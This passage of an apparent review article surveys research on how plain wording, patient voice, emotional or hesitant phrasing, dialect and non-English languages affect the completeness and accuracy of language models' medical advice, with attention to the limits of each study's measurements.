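| Plain and incomplete | Choose healthy foods that are gentle on your blood sugar. |

The second version has simpler wording than the first, while the third also has less content.

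Leaving things out can be part of explaining well. Patients forget much of what doctors tell them, and a reader who has to get through a paragraph on fetal enzymes may not reach the caffeine limit. The omission score counts a missing mechanism as a loss even when the advice stays the same, so some of the 0.117 points may reflect sensible editing.

Cutting background probably does not explain the whole effect. The actionability score depends on thresholds, timelines and next steps, and plain wording worsened that score too, by 0.078 points. A model that cut only background would have kept those details. Users who write "shot" instead of "vaccine" are not asking for fewer numbers, though the size of the harm is still uncertain.

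### What AI leaves out when it rewrites medical text

Researchers can compare a model's rewrite of an existing document with the original line by line. Alabed and colleagues pooled 38 studies in which models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, rewrote radiology reports for patients. Clinicians rated the completeness of the rewritten reports at 4.53 out of 5. About 7.2% of the reports contained an error, which could be missing, wrong or invented information. In the two studies that counted clinically significant errors separately, the rate was 0.9%.

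The models often made the reports longer when simplifying them, because they added definitions and explanations. Alabed and colleagues warn that the extra length can overload readers. The clinicians were more cautious about using the reports than the completeness score suggests. They rated suitability for release to patients at 3.93, and agreement that the reports could do no harm at 3.79.

How much a model leaves out may also depend on its instructions. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts rated summaries that a model had simplified. They judged the results complete in 78% of ratings when the model rewrote the whole document at once and in 92% when it worked section by section, perhaps because a model has less chance to skip something in a short passage. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

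Condensing a text is more likely to make it superficial than rewriting it in full. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors compared summaries of medical evidence written by the model and by people. They scored the model's summaries higher for information and readability, but found the level of detail satisfactory in only 49% of assessments. In most of the rest, they found the model's summaries too superficial, whereas complaints about the human summaries were split more evenly between too much detail and too little.

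A model has more freedom in a conversation because it must decide what to bring up. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as educators for people about to leave hospital. Another language model played the patients, drawing on 320 real cases and varying their health literacy (high or low), education and personality.

The best model, GPT-5.5, covered about 70% of the topics on a checklist that included the diagnosis, new drugs, follow-up visits and reasons to return to hospital. Only about 2 in 10,000 of its statements were wrong instructions. As in the test by Xu and colleagues, omissions were far more common than errors. The 70% probably understates what the model covered, because one checklist item is for procedures and counts against the model even when the patient had none.

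Jang and colleagues split their main results by personality but not by health literacy. GPT-5.5 covered 73% of topics with patients who played down their symptoms and 64% with distrustful ones. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to skeptical users showed a similar pattern.

### What readers understand

Plain language can greatly improve patients' understanding when no information is lost. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, recruited 576 patients without medical training at a German hospital. Each read either an original medical document or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Readers of a simplified MRI report answered 80.3% of questions about it correctly, compared with 53.7% for readers of the original.

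The prompt had instructed ChatGPT to preserve all clinically relevant information. The researchers had it simplify each of five documents ten times, checked the results against a list of the original's contents, and found nothing missing. They then showed readers one of these versions. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of simpler wording alone, and suggests that a model can keep the content when instructed to. In the test by Xu and colleagues, a prompt with a similar aim reduced the omission score in four of the five models.

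A larger experiment at Google had similar results. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplified ones or both. They had developed the simplification prompt over 824 rounds, using automated scores that penalized lost, added or distorted information. Across all topics, readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points on biomedical research texts (95% interval 8.7 to 20.6).

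The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. Google's Gemini kept the term "emphysema" and explained that it damages the air sacs in the lungs. But it also changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", which could mislead readers because doctors can diagnose a disease more often without more people having it.

Plain language summaries written by AI can be harder to understand than those written by people. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, had 150 people without medical training read summaries of research written by people or by a model. Readers gave both kinds similar ratings, although the summaries the model wrote when told to put simplicity first got the lowest ratings for simplicity. The model's summaries scored better on readability formulas,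 but readers answered more comprehension questions correctly after reading the human summaries, which were also the shortest. This gives some support to the view that shorter texts can serve readers better, though the human writers may have made better choices about what to include.

Letting readers ask questions may help them understand medical evidence. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people expert-written summaries of medical evidence. The same people later questioned a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote each of them a personal summary of a different study. Comprehension averaged 9.83 points with the personal summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones (p = 0.009). Twenty-seven people did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse. The gain may come from the conversation itself or from practice, because everyone read the expert summaries first.

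In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of each reader without any conversation. Its summaries provided 55% of the explanations readers had asked for, up from 33% without a profile. However, the share of added explanations that an automated check could confirm in the medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. An unconfirmed explanation is not necessarily false, but adding explanations for a particular reader creates more opportunities for error.

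People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to how well they have understood. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 people read simplified answers about prostate cancer. About 90% or more rated each answer as clear, but only 63% correctly understood one of the answers. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between readers' ratings of a summary and their comprehension, while Guo and colleagues found a weak one. This limits what the radiology studies can show, because Alabed and colleagues could pool only patients' ratings of their own understanding, which rose from 2.16 to 4.04 out of 5 with the simplified reports.

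Several of these experiments had few readers who struggle with health information. In Google's experiment, 86% of participants were very or extremely confident in understanding complex English. About three-quarters of the readers in Guo and colleagues' experiment had at least a bachelor's degree, and everyone in Chan and colleagues' experiment correctly answered a question about health statistics. Researchers could test whether the omissions matter by giving people with low health literacy the two plain versions of the GI advice and seeing who chooses the right foods.

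## Experiments on how patients describe their symptoms

Plain wording led models to give less complete answers to general health questions. Wording can do further harm when a patient describes symptoms, because the model must infer from the description what is wrong and how urgent it is. Researchers measure this by describing the same illness in different ways and checking whether the diagnosis or triage advice changes.

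### One illness in three voices

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices each. The clinical voice resembles a doctor's notes. In the socioeconomic voice, patients talk about money and work along with their symptoms. In the cultural voice, they talk about family and tradition and describe their bodies in metaphors. The researchers told the model not to use demographic labels. They used an automated check to confirm that each retelling kept every fact of the original, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found nothing missing or altered.

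Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered all 3,000 versions:

| Voice | Average accuracy | Average length | Age given in figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 63.5% | 117 words | 99.9% |
| Socioeconomic | 54.6% | 261 words | 50.7% |
| Cultural | 53.1% | 301 words | 52.1% |

On average, the models got 36.5% of the cases wrong in the clinical voice and 46.2% wrong in the two patient voices, or 26% more errors. Singh and colleagues estimate the drop in accuracy at 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.2 to 11.0. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical one. In the voice each model handled worst, accuracy dropped by 6.9 to 16.4 points.

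In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become irritable and forgetful, struggles to find words, and has accused a customer of witchcraft. The correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. The most tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical version, the man denies having hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models interpreted the metaphor as a symptom.

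The socioeconomic version of the same case casts doubt on that explanation. In it, the man says only that he "ain't seeing things" and doesn't mention phantoms, yet the models gave exactly the same spread of answers as in the cultural version. This version also ended with a full copy of the original vignette, which plainly states that he has no hallucinations. The metaphor may have contributed to the error in the cultural version, but something the two versions share, such as their length or the first-person account, could explain both results.

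### Length, added details and missing ages

Singh and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain the gap across all 1,000 cases. Length seems to matter little, since the gap was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the retellings and 9.8 for the longer half. Added content could also contribute, because patients in the retellings often mention a home remedy or an exposure that is not in the original case. An LLM judge found at least one medically relevant addition in 86% of the socioeconomic retellings and 79% of the cultural ones, compared with 23% of the clinical ones. But in the 344 cases where neither patient's voice added more than one such detail, the gap was still 9.4 points.

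Missing ages explain a small part of the gap. When both retellings gave the patient's age in figures, the gap was 8.5 points. In the 106 cases that also had few additions, it was 6.5 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 10.5.

In 84 socioeconomic versions, the Google model mistakenly copied out the whole original vignette after the patient's story, as it did for the shopkeeper. These versions contained every original fact, yet the models still did 6.8 points worse than with the clinical voice. Extra material therefore seems to hurt performance even when no facts are missing, although these 84 cases are not a random sample.

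None of these checks isolates the effect of voice. Singh and colleagues generated the clinical retellings at a temperature of 0.25 and the others at 0.90. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so it could explain part of the difference between the patients' voices and the clinical one. The clinical retellings are also in the third person, while the others are in the first. The researchers did not make a neutral retelling at the higher temperature and a similar length, which would have separated the effect of voice from that of rewriting. They therefore describe their result as sensitivity to these particular retellings and do not claim that voice is the cause. Yang and colleagues call for a similar control, though random instability alone is unlikely to lower the accuracy of all 12 models in both voices.

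The larger difficulty is that the experiment cannot show whether the drop in quality is greater for some groups of patients. It includes no first-person account by a patient without money worries or metaphors, so it cannot compare poorer patients, or those from particular cultures, with other patients who write in their own words. The results for the two patients' voices differ by only 1.5 points. Real patients do write long first-person accounts with stray details, so the result is bad news for patients in general, whichever feature is responsible.

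The voices are also somewhat artificial. In the shopkeeper's cultural version, the names of things hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket". On a scale of 1 to 5, the physicians rated the realism of the cultural retellings at 4.19 and the clinical ones at 4.89, but they agreed poorly with one another. Singh and colleagues regard the voices as templates rather than depictions of real communities.

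Larger models were more accurate overall, but their gaps were no smaller. The gap halved when the models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette, so it is at least partly reversible. The largest model compared had 24 billion parameters, small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers, and by late 2026 the strongest chatbots were far more capable. The closest result for a newer model is that GPT-5.2 lost 4.2 points with the combined cultural edits of Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri.

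### Emotional and hesitant wording

Smaller edits come closer to isolating the effect of tone. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) took messages to cancer doctors and health questions from Reddit, and changed each in nine ways. One edit made the patient sound more emotional ("Oh god, I've developed a rash"), and another made the patient sound hesitant, with words such as "maybe" and "I think". The others added typos, stray spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or in lower case, or changed or removed the patient's gender.

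The researchers collected replies from GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used the smaller Llama to extract three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. They then compared how often these decisions changed when they altered the message with how often they changed between repeated runs of the unaltered message.

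Emotional wording had the largest effect, changing the advice about managing at home in 12.9 percentage points more cases than repetition alone did. The increase over repetition was 9.8 points for hesitant wording. Edits with no emotional content also had an effect, with increases of 6.4 points for stray spaces and 5.4 for capitals.

In a separate test, the same four models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases. Editing the cases lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average, and very different edits had similar effects. Typing a vignette in capitals lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.7. This looks more like general fragility than a response to any particular kind of patient. Emotional wording may be an exception, since only expressive language had effects that passed the strictest test in Yang and colleagues' re-analysis.

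After the edits, the models wrongly told women to manage at home more often than they did men. When the messages contained stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all signs of gender from the messages and had each model guess whether the writer was a man or a woman. The advice also differed by guessed gender, which suggests that writing style can act as a cue to patients' identity even when they don't state it.

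### Comparisons with human readers

Doctors might also react to a patient's tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how 36 medical students, GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med responded to the same altered messages. All of them answered the same three yes-or-no questions about care. The students advised managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never advised it and almost always recommended a test or other resource.

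The researchers also report that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and tone, but their measure makes this hard to judge. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing a reader's answer to the original message reduces uncertainty about the same reader's answer to the altered one. It is low for any reader who nearly always gives the same answer, however consistent that reader is. For example, a student who says yes to half of the messages and changes one answer in five after the edit scores 0.28 bits, while a model that says yes to 2% of the messages and never changes an answer scores only 0.14 bits. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how rarely they advised managing at home.

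The way cases were presented also affected the students' advice. When they read AI-written summaries of conversations with patients instead of the original vignettes, they advised managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down some symptoms.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with ten physicians averaging 12 years of experience. Three physicians read each unaltered case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Other physicians read the altered versions, so nobody saw the same case twice. The edits to tone were milder than before, adding at most one or two words per sentence. One edit changed a woman's complaint that her arms "sometimes hurt" when she sneezes to "really sometimes hurt".

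GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the unaltered cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points under emotional wording. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points. The 91.7% includes exam-style cases, but the researchers changed the tone only of the Reddit posts and the cancer messages, so it is fairest to compare scores within each source. GPT-4o lost about 10 points on both, falling from 89.9% to 79.8% on the Reddit posts and from 90.8% to 80.5% on the cancer messages.

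The physicians' scores also fell, by about 5 points on each source. Part of that drop may be an artifact, because each physician's own vote helped set the right answer for the unaltered cases but not for the altered ones. Some of it may be real, either because emotional wording sways doctors too or because the edit changed how severe the symptoms seemed.

To deal with that last possibility, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the edit. The changes below are averages over four edits (emotional wording, hesitant wording, swapped gender and removed gender):

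| | Accuracy on all unaltered cases | Change when physicians' majority advice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The researchers kept only cases where the edit had not changed the physicians' majority advice, so the physicians' small change is expected and the models' losses are more informative. Averaged over the three questions, GPT-4o lost about 5 points on these cases under emotional wording alone, roughly half of its original drop.

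MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed least but was the least accurate. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84 to 86%, well above both MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1-32B. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other four are open models of moderate size, so the losses may be smaller in the leading systems of late 2026.

### Whether models advise too little care or too much

The two studies of patients' messages seem to disagree about the direction of the errors, mostly because the researchers counted different things. *The Medium is the Message* reports that changing a message's wording reduces the care that models recommend, while *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that models recommend unnecessary care, and more of it after a message is edited.

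The 2025 measure of reduced care includes only changes toward less care, such as a reply that no longer advises a clinic visit. It has no counterpart for changes toward more care. However, the researchers also report the rate of all changes. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the definitions indicate, subtracting one from the other gives the changes toward more care. The figures are in percentage points above the rate between repeated runs, so a negative number means fewer changes than repetition alone produced:

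| Wording | Decision | All changes | Toward less care | Toward more care (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Manage at home | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Emotional | See a clinician | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Emotional | Test or other resource | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Hesitant | Manage at home | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Hesitant | See a clinician | 1.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Hesitant | Test or other resource | 1.5 | −0.6 | 2.1 |

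Emotional wording shifted advice about managing at home toward more care about as often as toward less, and when it changed advice about tests, it mostly added them. Hesitant wording increased the recommended care more often than it reduced it. Only the advice to see a clinician shifted toward less care, and it also did so after several other edits, such as typing in lower case. These estimates are uncertain by several points, but they do not show a general shift toward less care.

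The researchers' statement that overall accuracy did not change in this part of the study supports this reading, because other changes must have corrected about as many errors as the edits introduced. So does their stated aim, which was to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably happen.

The 2026 finding concerns a different comparison, between models and physicians. For example, physicians might send 60 of 100 patients to a clinic where a model sends 75. If a change of wording then led the model to add eight patients and drop four, someone could correctly report reduced care by counting only the dropped patients, or unnecessary care by comparing the new total of 79 with the physicians' 60. *The MedPerturb Dataset* had already pointed to excess care in 2025, when the models almost never advised patients to manage at home.

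Two cases from the 2026 study show that hesitant wording can lead models to recommend too much care or too little. In one, a person has stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version, and none of the five models recommended them for the original, but all five did once the patient sounded unsure. In the other, a patient in cancer treatment has had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week. The edit added little more than "some" and "likely", and four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and tests. Most of the physicians thought both were needed in either version.

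Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, making this the more typical error. Withholding needed care was rarer but may still do more harm, since a missed visit for a cancer patient who cannot swallow properly is more serious than a needless test for stomach pain. The balance also depends on the model, as DeepSeek-R1-32B often made both kinds of error and Qwen2.5-32B was more likely than several others to withhold care that a patient needed.

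### Dialect

Dialect can reveal a person's background even if they don't state it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, dialect alone was enough to bring out covert prejudice in general-purpose models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues did not test medical advice, and a model could show prejudice against speakers of African American English and still diagnose their illnesses correctly.

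Dialect does seem to reduce accuracy on general questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models, including GPT-4o mini, did worse on average when multiple-choice questions were in dialects other than standard American English. The largest losses were in Singaporean English and African American English. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, these losses ranged from 7 to 20 points among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Counting only those questions exaggerates the loss, because accuracy on them starts at 100% and can only fall, but accuracy also fell across all the questions. Newer models can also do worse with nonstandard English, as ChatGPT-5.2 did with imitations of French and Arabic speakers' English.

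A medical test from May 2026 covers two kinds of English spoken in Nigeria. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, wrote 20 cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin (which about 120 million people speak) and English with Yoruba features. Two models had to decide whether each patient had COVID-19, another kind of pneumonia or neither. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 20:

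| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | N-ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 16 | 17 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 13 | 11 |
| Yoruba-inflected English | 12 | 15 |

Llama's accuracy fell from 80% to 65% in Pidgin because it changed its diagnosis in only three of the 20 cases, each time from right to wrong. An exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages and accents, diagnosed six fewer cases correctly in Pidgin. It changed its diagnosis in 10 of the 20 cases, and the p-value is between about 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many of those changes were from one wrong answer to another. The paper calls the drops in accuracy significant but doesn't report a test of them.

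It would be surprising if a model made for Nigeria did worse in Pidgin than a small general-purpose one. Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that N-ATLAS learned the formal Pidgin of BBC broadcasts rather than the everyday Pidgin that patients use in clinics. They did not test this explanation. Doing so would require many more than 20 cases, each in both kinds of Pidgin.

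## Comparisons across languages

Nigerian Pidgin and African American English share most of their vocabulary with standard English. But *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 82% of the world's population speaks English as neither a first nor a second language. To test whether questions in other languages get equally good answers, researchers compare the answers to a prompt and its translation. This comparison is harder to control than one that only inserts a label, because translation changes every word.

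### An early comparison in four languages

Jin and colleagues took 2,070 health questions with expert answers from three English collections and used machine translation to make Spanish, Chinese and Hindi versions. They tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and MedAlpaca, a smaller medical model. GPT-3.5 answered each question and then compared its own answer with the expert's. Pooling the three collections gives these shares of GPT-3.5's answers:

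| Language | More comprehensive and appropriate than the expert's | Less comprehensive and appropriate | Contradicted the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 79.8% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77.2% | 11.7% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 28.3% | 5.4% |

Answers in the other languages were less complete and less accurate than those in English. Hindi answers were ten times as likely as English ones to contradict the expert, though most did not. Medical experts checked 103 of GPT-3.5's judgments in each language. They agreed with 94% in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. The researchers could recruit only two experts for each batch of Chinese answers and one for each batch of Hindi answers, so the figures are least certain for these two languages, which also had the largest gaps from English.

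The researchers also measured consistency by asking each question ten times and comparing the replies. In Hindi, the overlap in word pairs was about half that in English. Measured similarity in meaning was only 3% lower, so most of the inconsistency was in wording.

The third measure, verifiability, was whether GPT-3.5 could distinguish correct answers from wrong or irrelevant ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its scores on the largest collection were 0.92 in English, 0.87 in Spanish, 0.68 in Chinese and 0.62 in Hindi. Its verdicts on health claims in Hindi were therefore not much better than guesses.

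### Nine languages in 2026

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), released in August, tested 14 newer models on 1,000 items in each of nine languages. Of these items, 600 have one correct choice. Half of those are exam questions, and half ask how two medical statements are logically related. The other 400 items need a written answer. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language checked every machine-translated question and reference answer against the English original, so the correct answer is the same in every language. The first expert corrected the translation, and the second checked the corrections.

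Averaged over the 14 models, accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than in English for German, Spanish and Portuguese, and about 6 points lower for Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower for Swahili and 28.9 points lower for Zulu. The models differed greatly, as the average accuracy of seven of them on the six sets of fixed-answer items shows:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
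| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning mode) | 81.8% | 65.6% | 30.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that the five commercial models (the first five in the table) lose only 1.9 to 5.5 points in "lower-resource" languages, which have less digital text. But that group includes Thai, in which models do about as well as in Japanese. In Zulu, the same five models score 6 to 13 points lower than in English. Claude Sonnet 5 gets about one more question in every eight wrong in Zulu than in English. GPT-5.4's drop of about 1.5 points in Swahili is small enough that it could be due to chance.

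Some of the loss in the open models is not medical error. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3 scored 1.3% on one set of Zulu exam questions, far below what guessing would give, probably because it failed to reply with a valid answer letter.

An LLM judge gave the written answers of ten models scores from 1 to 5 that combined completeness, agreement with the reference answer, and clinical quality and safety. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, while all eight open models did worse in the lower-resource languages. Across the ten models, 10% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms. The models were told to answer without explanations, so these scores may understate how complete their ordinary replies would be.

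### Patients' questions in Spanish and Chinese

Studies of single conditions are smaller, but specialists grade the answers. In *Linguistic disparities in artificial intelligence-generated patient education for total hip arthroplasty*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft Copilot ten common questions about hip replacement in English and Spanish. Medical experts graded the replies from 1 to 4. The Spanish replies scored significantly lower across the three models combined (p = 0.014), but the drop was not significant within any single model. Ten questions are too few to measure the gap in any one model. A small gap would be consistent with Chen and colleagues' results for Spanish.

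Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, tested much newer models on another hip problem, in which bone at the top of the thigh dies. Two orthopedic specialists graded six models' replies to 36 questions in English and Chinese. Median accuracy was 5 out of 5 for every model in both languages.

Actionability depended more on the language. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 gave less actionable replies in Chinese, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more actionable ones. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, had higher median scores in Chinese (42.9%) than in English (28.6%). For both ChatGPT and Claude, one of 36 replies in English had minor safety-related omissions, compared with five of 36 in Chinese. An exact McNemar's test on counts this small cannot give a p-value below 0.125 for either model, so the difference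 could be due to chance. The specialists found no serious safety problem in either language.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested low-risk questions, as most models left out less in Chinese than in English. On average, scores in Chinese were better by 0.145 points for omissions, 0.154 for completeness and 0.113 for actionability. For formal questions with technical wording, omission scores were 0.08 to 0.34 points better in Chinese for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. Only Llama 3.3 70B did worse in Chinese, by 0.11 points. Plain wording worsened the answers by about as much in Chinese as in English.

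The two studies disagree about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it is unclear why. The studies tested different versions, and Cao and colleagues left web search on for models that had it. They also rated actionability on a general scale for patient leaflets, while Xu and colleagues used a checklist for each question.

### Messages from India and questions from Africa

Translated exam questions often leave out the scripts and mixtures of languages that people use every day. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organization. Many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters, and 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were written this way. The researchers had models label 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages as emergencies, not emergencies, or too vague to tell.

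Most models did about as well with messages in native script as in English. When the same languages were written in Latin letters, the leading models' overall scores were 1 to 8 points lower than with native script, and some models scored as much as 24 points lower in Nepali. Women who use different scripts may ask about different things, so the researchers also had GPT-4o translate 453 standard prompts into both scripts. Scores were still an average of 5.4 points lower in Latin letters.

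The overall score can hide the errors that matter most. These are the averages for four leading models on the real messages:

| Result | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognized | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency labeled non-urgent | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency labeled too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-urgent message recognized | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
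| Non-urgent message labeled an emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The most dangerous error, labeling an emergency as non-urgent, was most common in native script, although native script had the better overall score. With romanized text, the models more often labeled messages as too vague to classify. For example, GPT-4o labeled a romanized Hindi question about what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy as too vague, but correctly labeled a similar question in Marathi script as non-urgent. A chatbot that asks for details when a message is vague may do less harm than one that wrongly reassures the patient.

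Tests of general knowledge show much larger gaps for Indian languages. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency* (2026) tested nine open models in 18 Indian languages and found accuracy up to about 50 points lower than in English. When questions mixed the Indian language with English, accuracy came within about 5 points of English. Mixing does not always help this much. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Tanveer Singh (2026) found that three models gave substantially more false answers in both Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, than in English.

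The task may explain why native script did so much better in the triage test. Khullar and colleagues gave the models triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms, so the models mainly had to understand the message. A factual question also requires the model to recall something it may have learned mostly from English text.

A model's answers can be worse in one language than in another and still be better than the available care. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, they report that the models they tested did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still better than local clinicians.

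### Why some gaps are larger

The amount of text available for training explains much of the pattern. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that models do better in African languages with more data. GPT-4o did worst in languages with little data, such as Wolof, and better in Zulu and Hausa. Gaps can therefore be larger than the one Chen and colleagues found for Zulu, the weakest language in their test. Chinese has a vast amount of text, so a result for Chinese is weak evidence of how models perform in languages with less.

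The developer's home country does not reliably predict how well a model answers in Chinese. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen left out less in Chinese than in English, but so did the American models GPT-5.4 and Claude. Llama's weakness in Chinese probably reflects its intended use more than its American origin, because Meta does not list Chinese among the languages Llama 3.3 supports. Xu and colleagues also tested two medical models. Llama3-Med42-8B, which builds on Llama, had severe omissions in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones. HuatuoGPT-3-32B, a Chinese model, had them in 7% and 9%. HuatuoGPT is also four times as large, which may explain its lower rates overall but not why only Med42 did much worse in Chinese. Medical training does not seem to make up for weak language skills, since the three medical models that Chen and colleagues tested lost 14 to 21 points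 in lower-resource languages.

A model can also seem better in one language because the reference answer matches medical practice where that language is spoken. For most questions, Xu and colleagues list an English-language guideline and a Chinese one, but each question has a single checklist. The folic acid checklist calls for supplements from at least three months before conception, while the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends at least one month. An English reply that follows American advice could therefore lose points. It is unknown how much of the Chinese advantage comes from such mismatches. A fair comparison would accept both answers, because this difference between countries is warranted.

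### Errors in the measurement

A poor translation can make a question harder, and the resulting errors can be mistaken for a weakness in the model. To measure this effect, Chen and colleagues gave the models both the original machine translations and the corrected ones. Scores on the fixed-answer items shifted by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down.

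Much of these shifts could be noise, though the researchers attribute them to translation. The experts had changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu. Each model answered each question once, with some randomness, and each set of exam questions had only 75 items. If a model's result changed at random on a tenth of them, its score would typically move by about 3 points. The average shift in English was only 0.2 points, but rises and falls cancel out in that figure and not in the figures for the other languages.

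LLM judges may also be stricter in some languages than in others. Chen and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.5, with medical experts on 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The judge's average score almost matched the experts' in Thai, but was 0.44 points lower in Chinese and 0.76 points lower in Japanese. Both gaps are larger than the average drop in the judge's scores from English to either language, which was at most 0.27 points. Different experts graded each language, so the Japanese experts may instead have been more lenient than the others.

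Nobody checked the judge in Swahili or Zulu, where the gaps were largest. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language teaching, compared another judge, GPT-5.2, with native speakers of ten African languages. GPT-5.2 usually gave lower scores than the speakers did, and the differences were larger in Yoruba and Zulu. The gap in written Zulu answers may therefore be exaggerated. However, losses were also largest in Zulu on the fixed-answer items, which need no judge.

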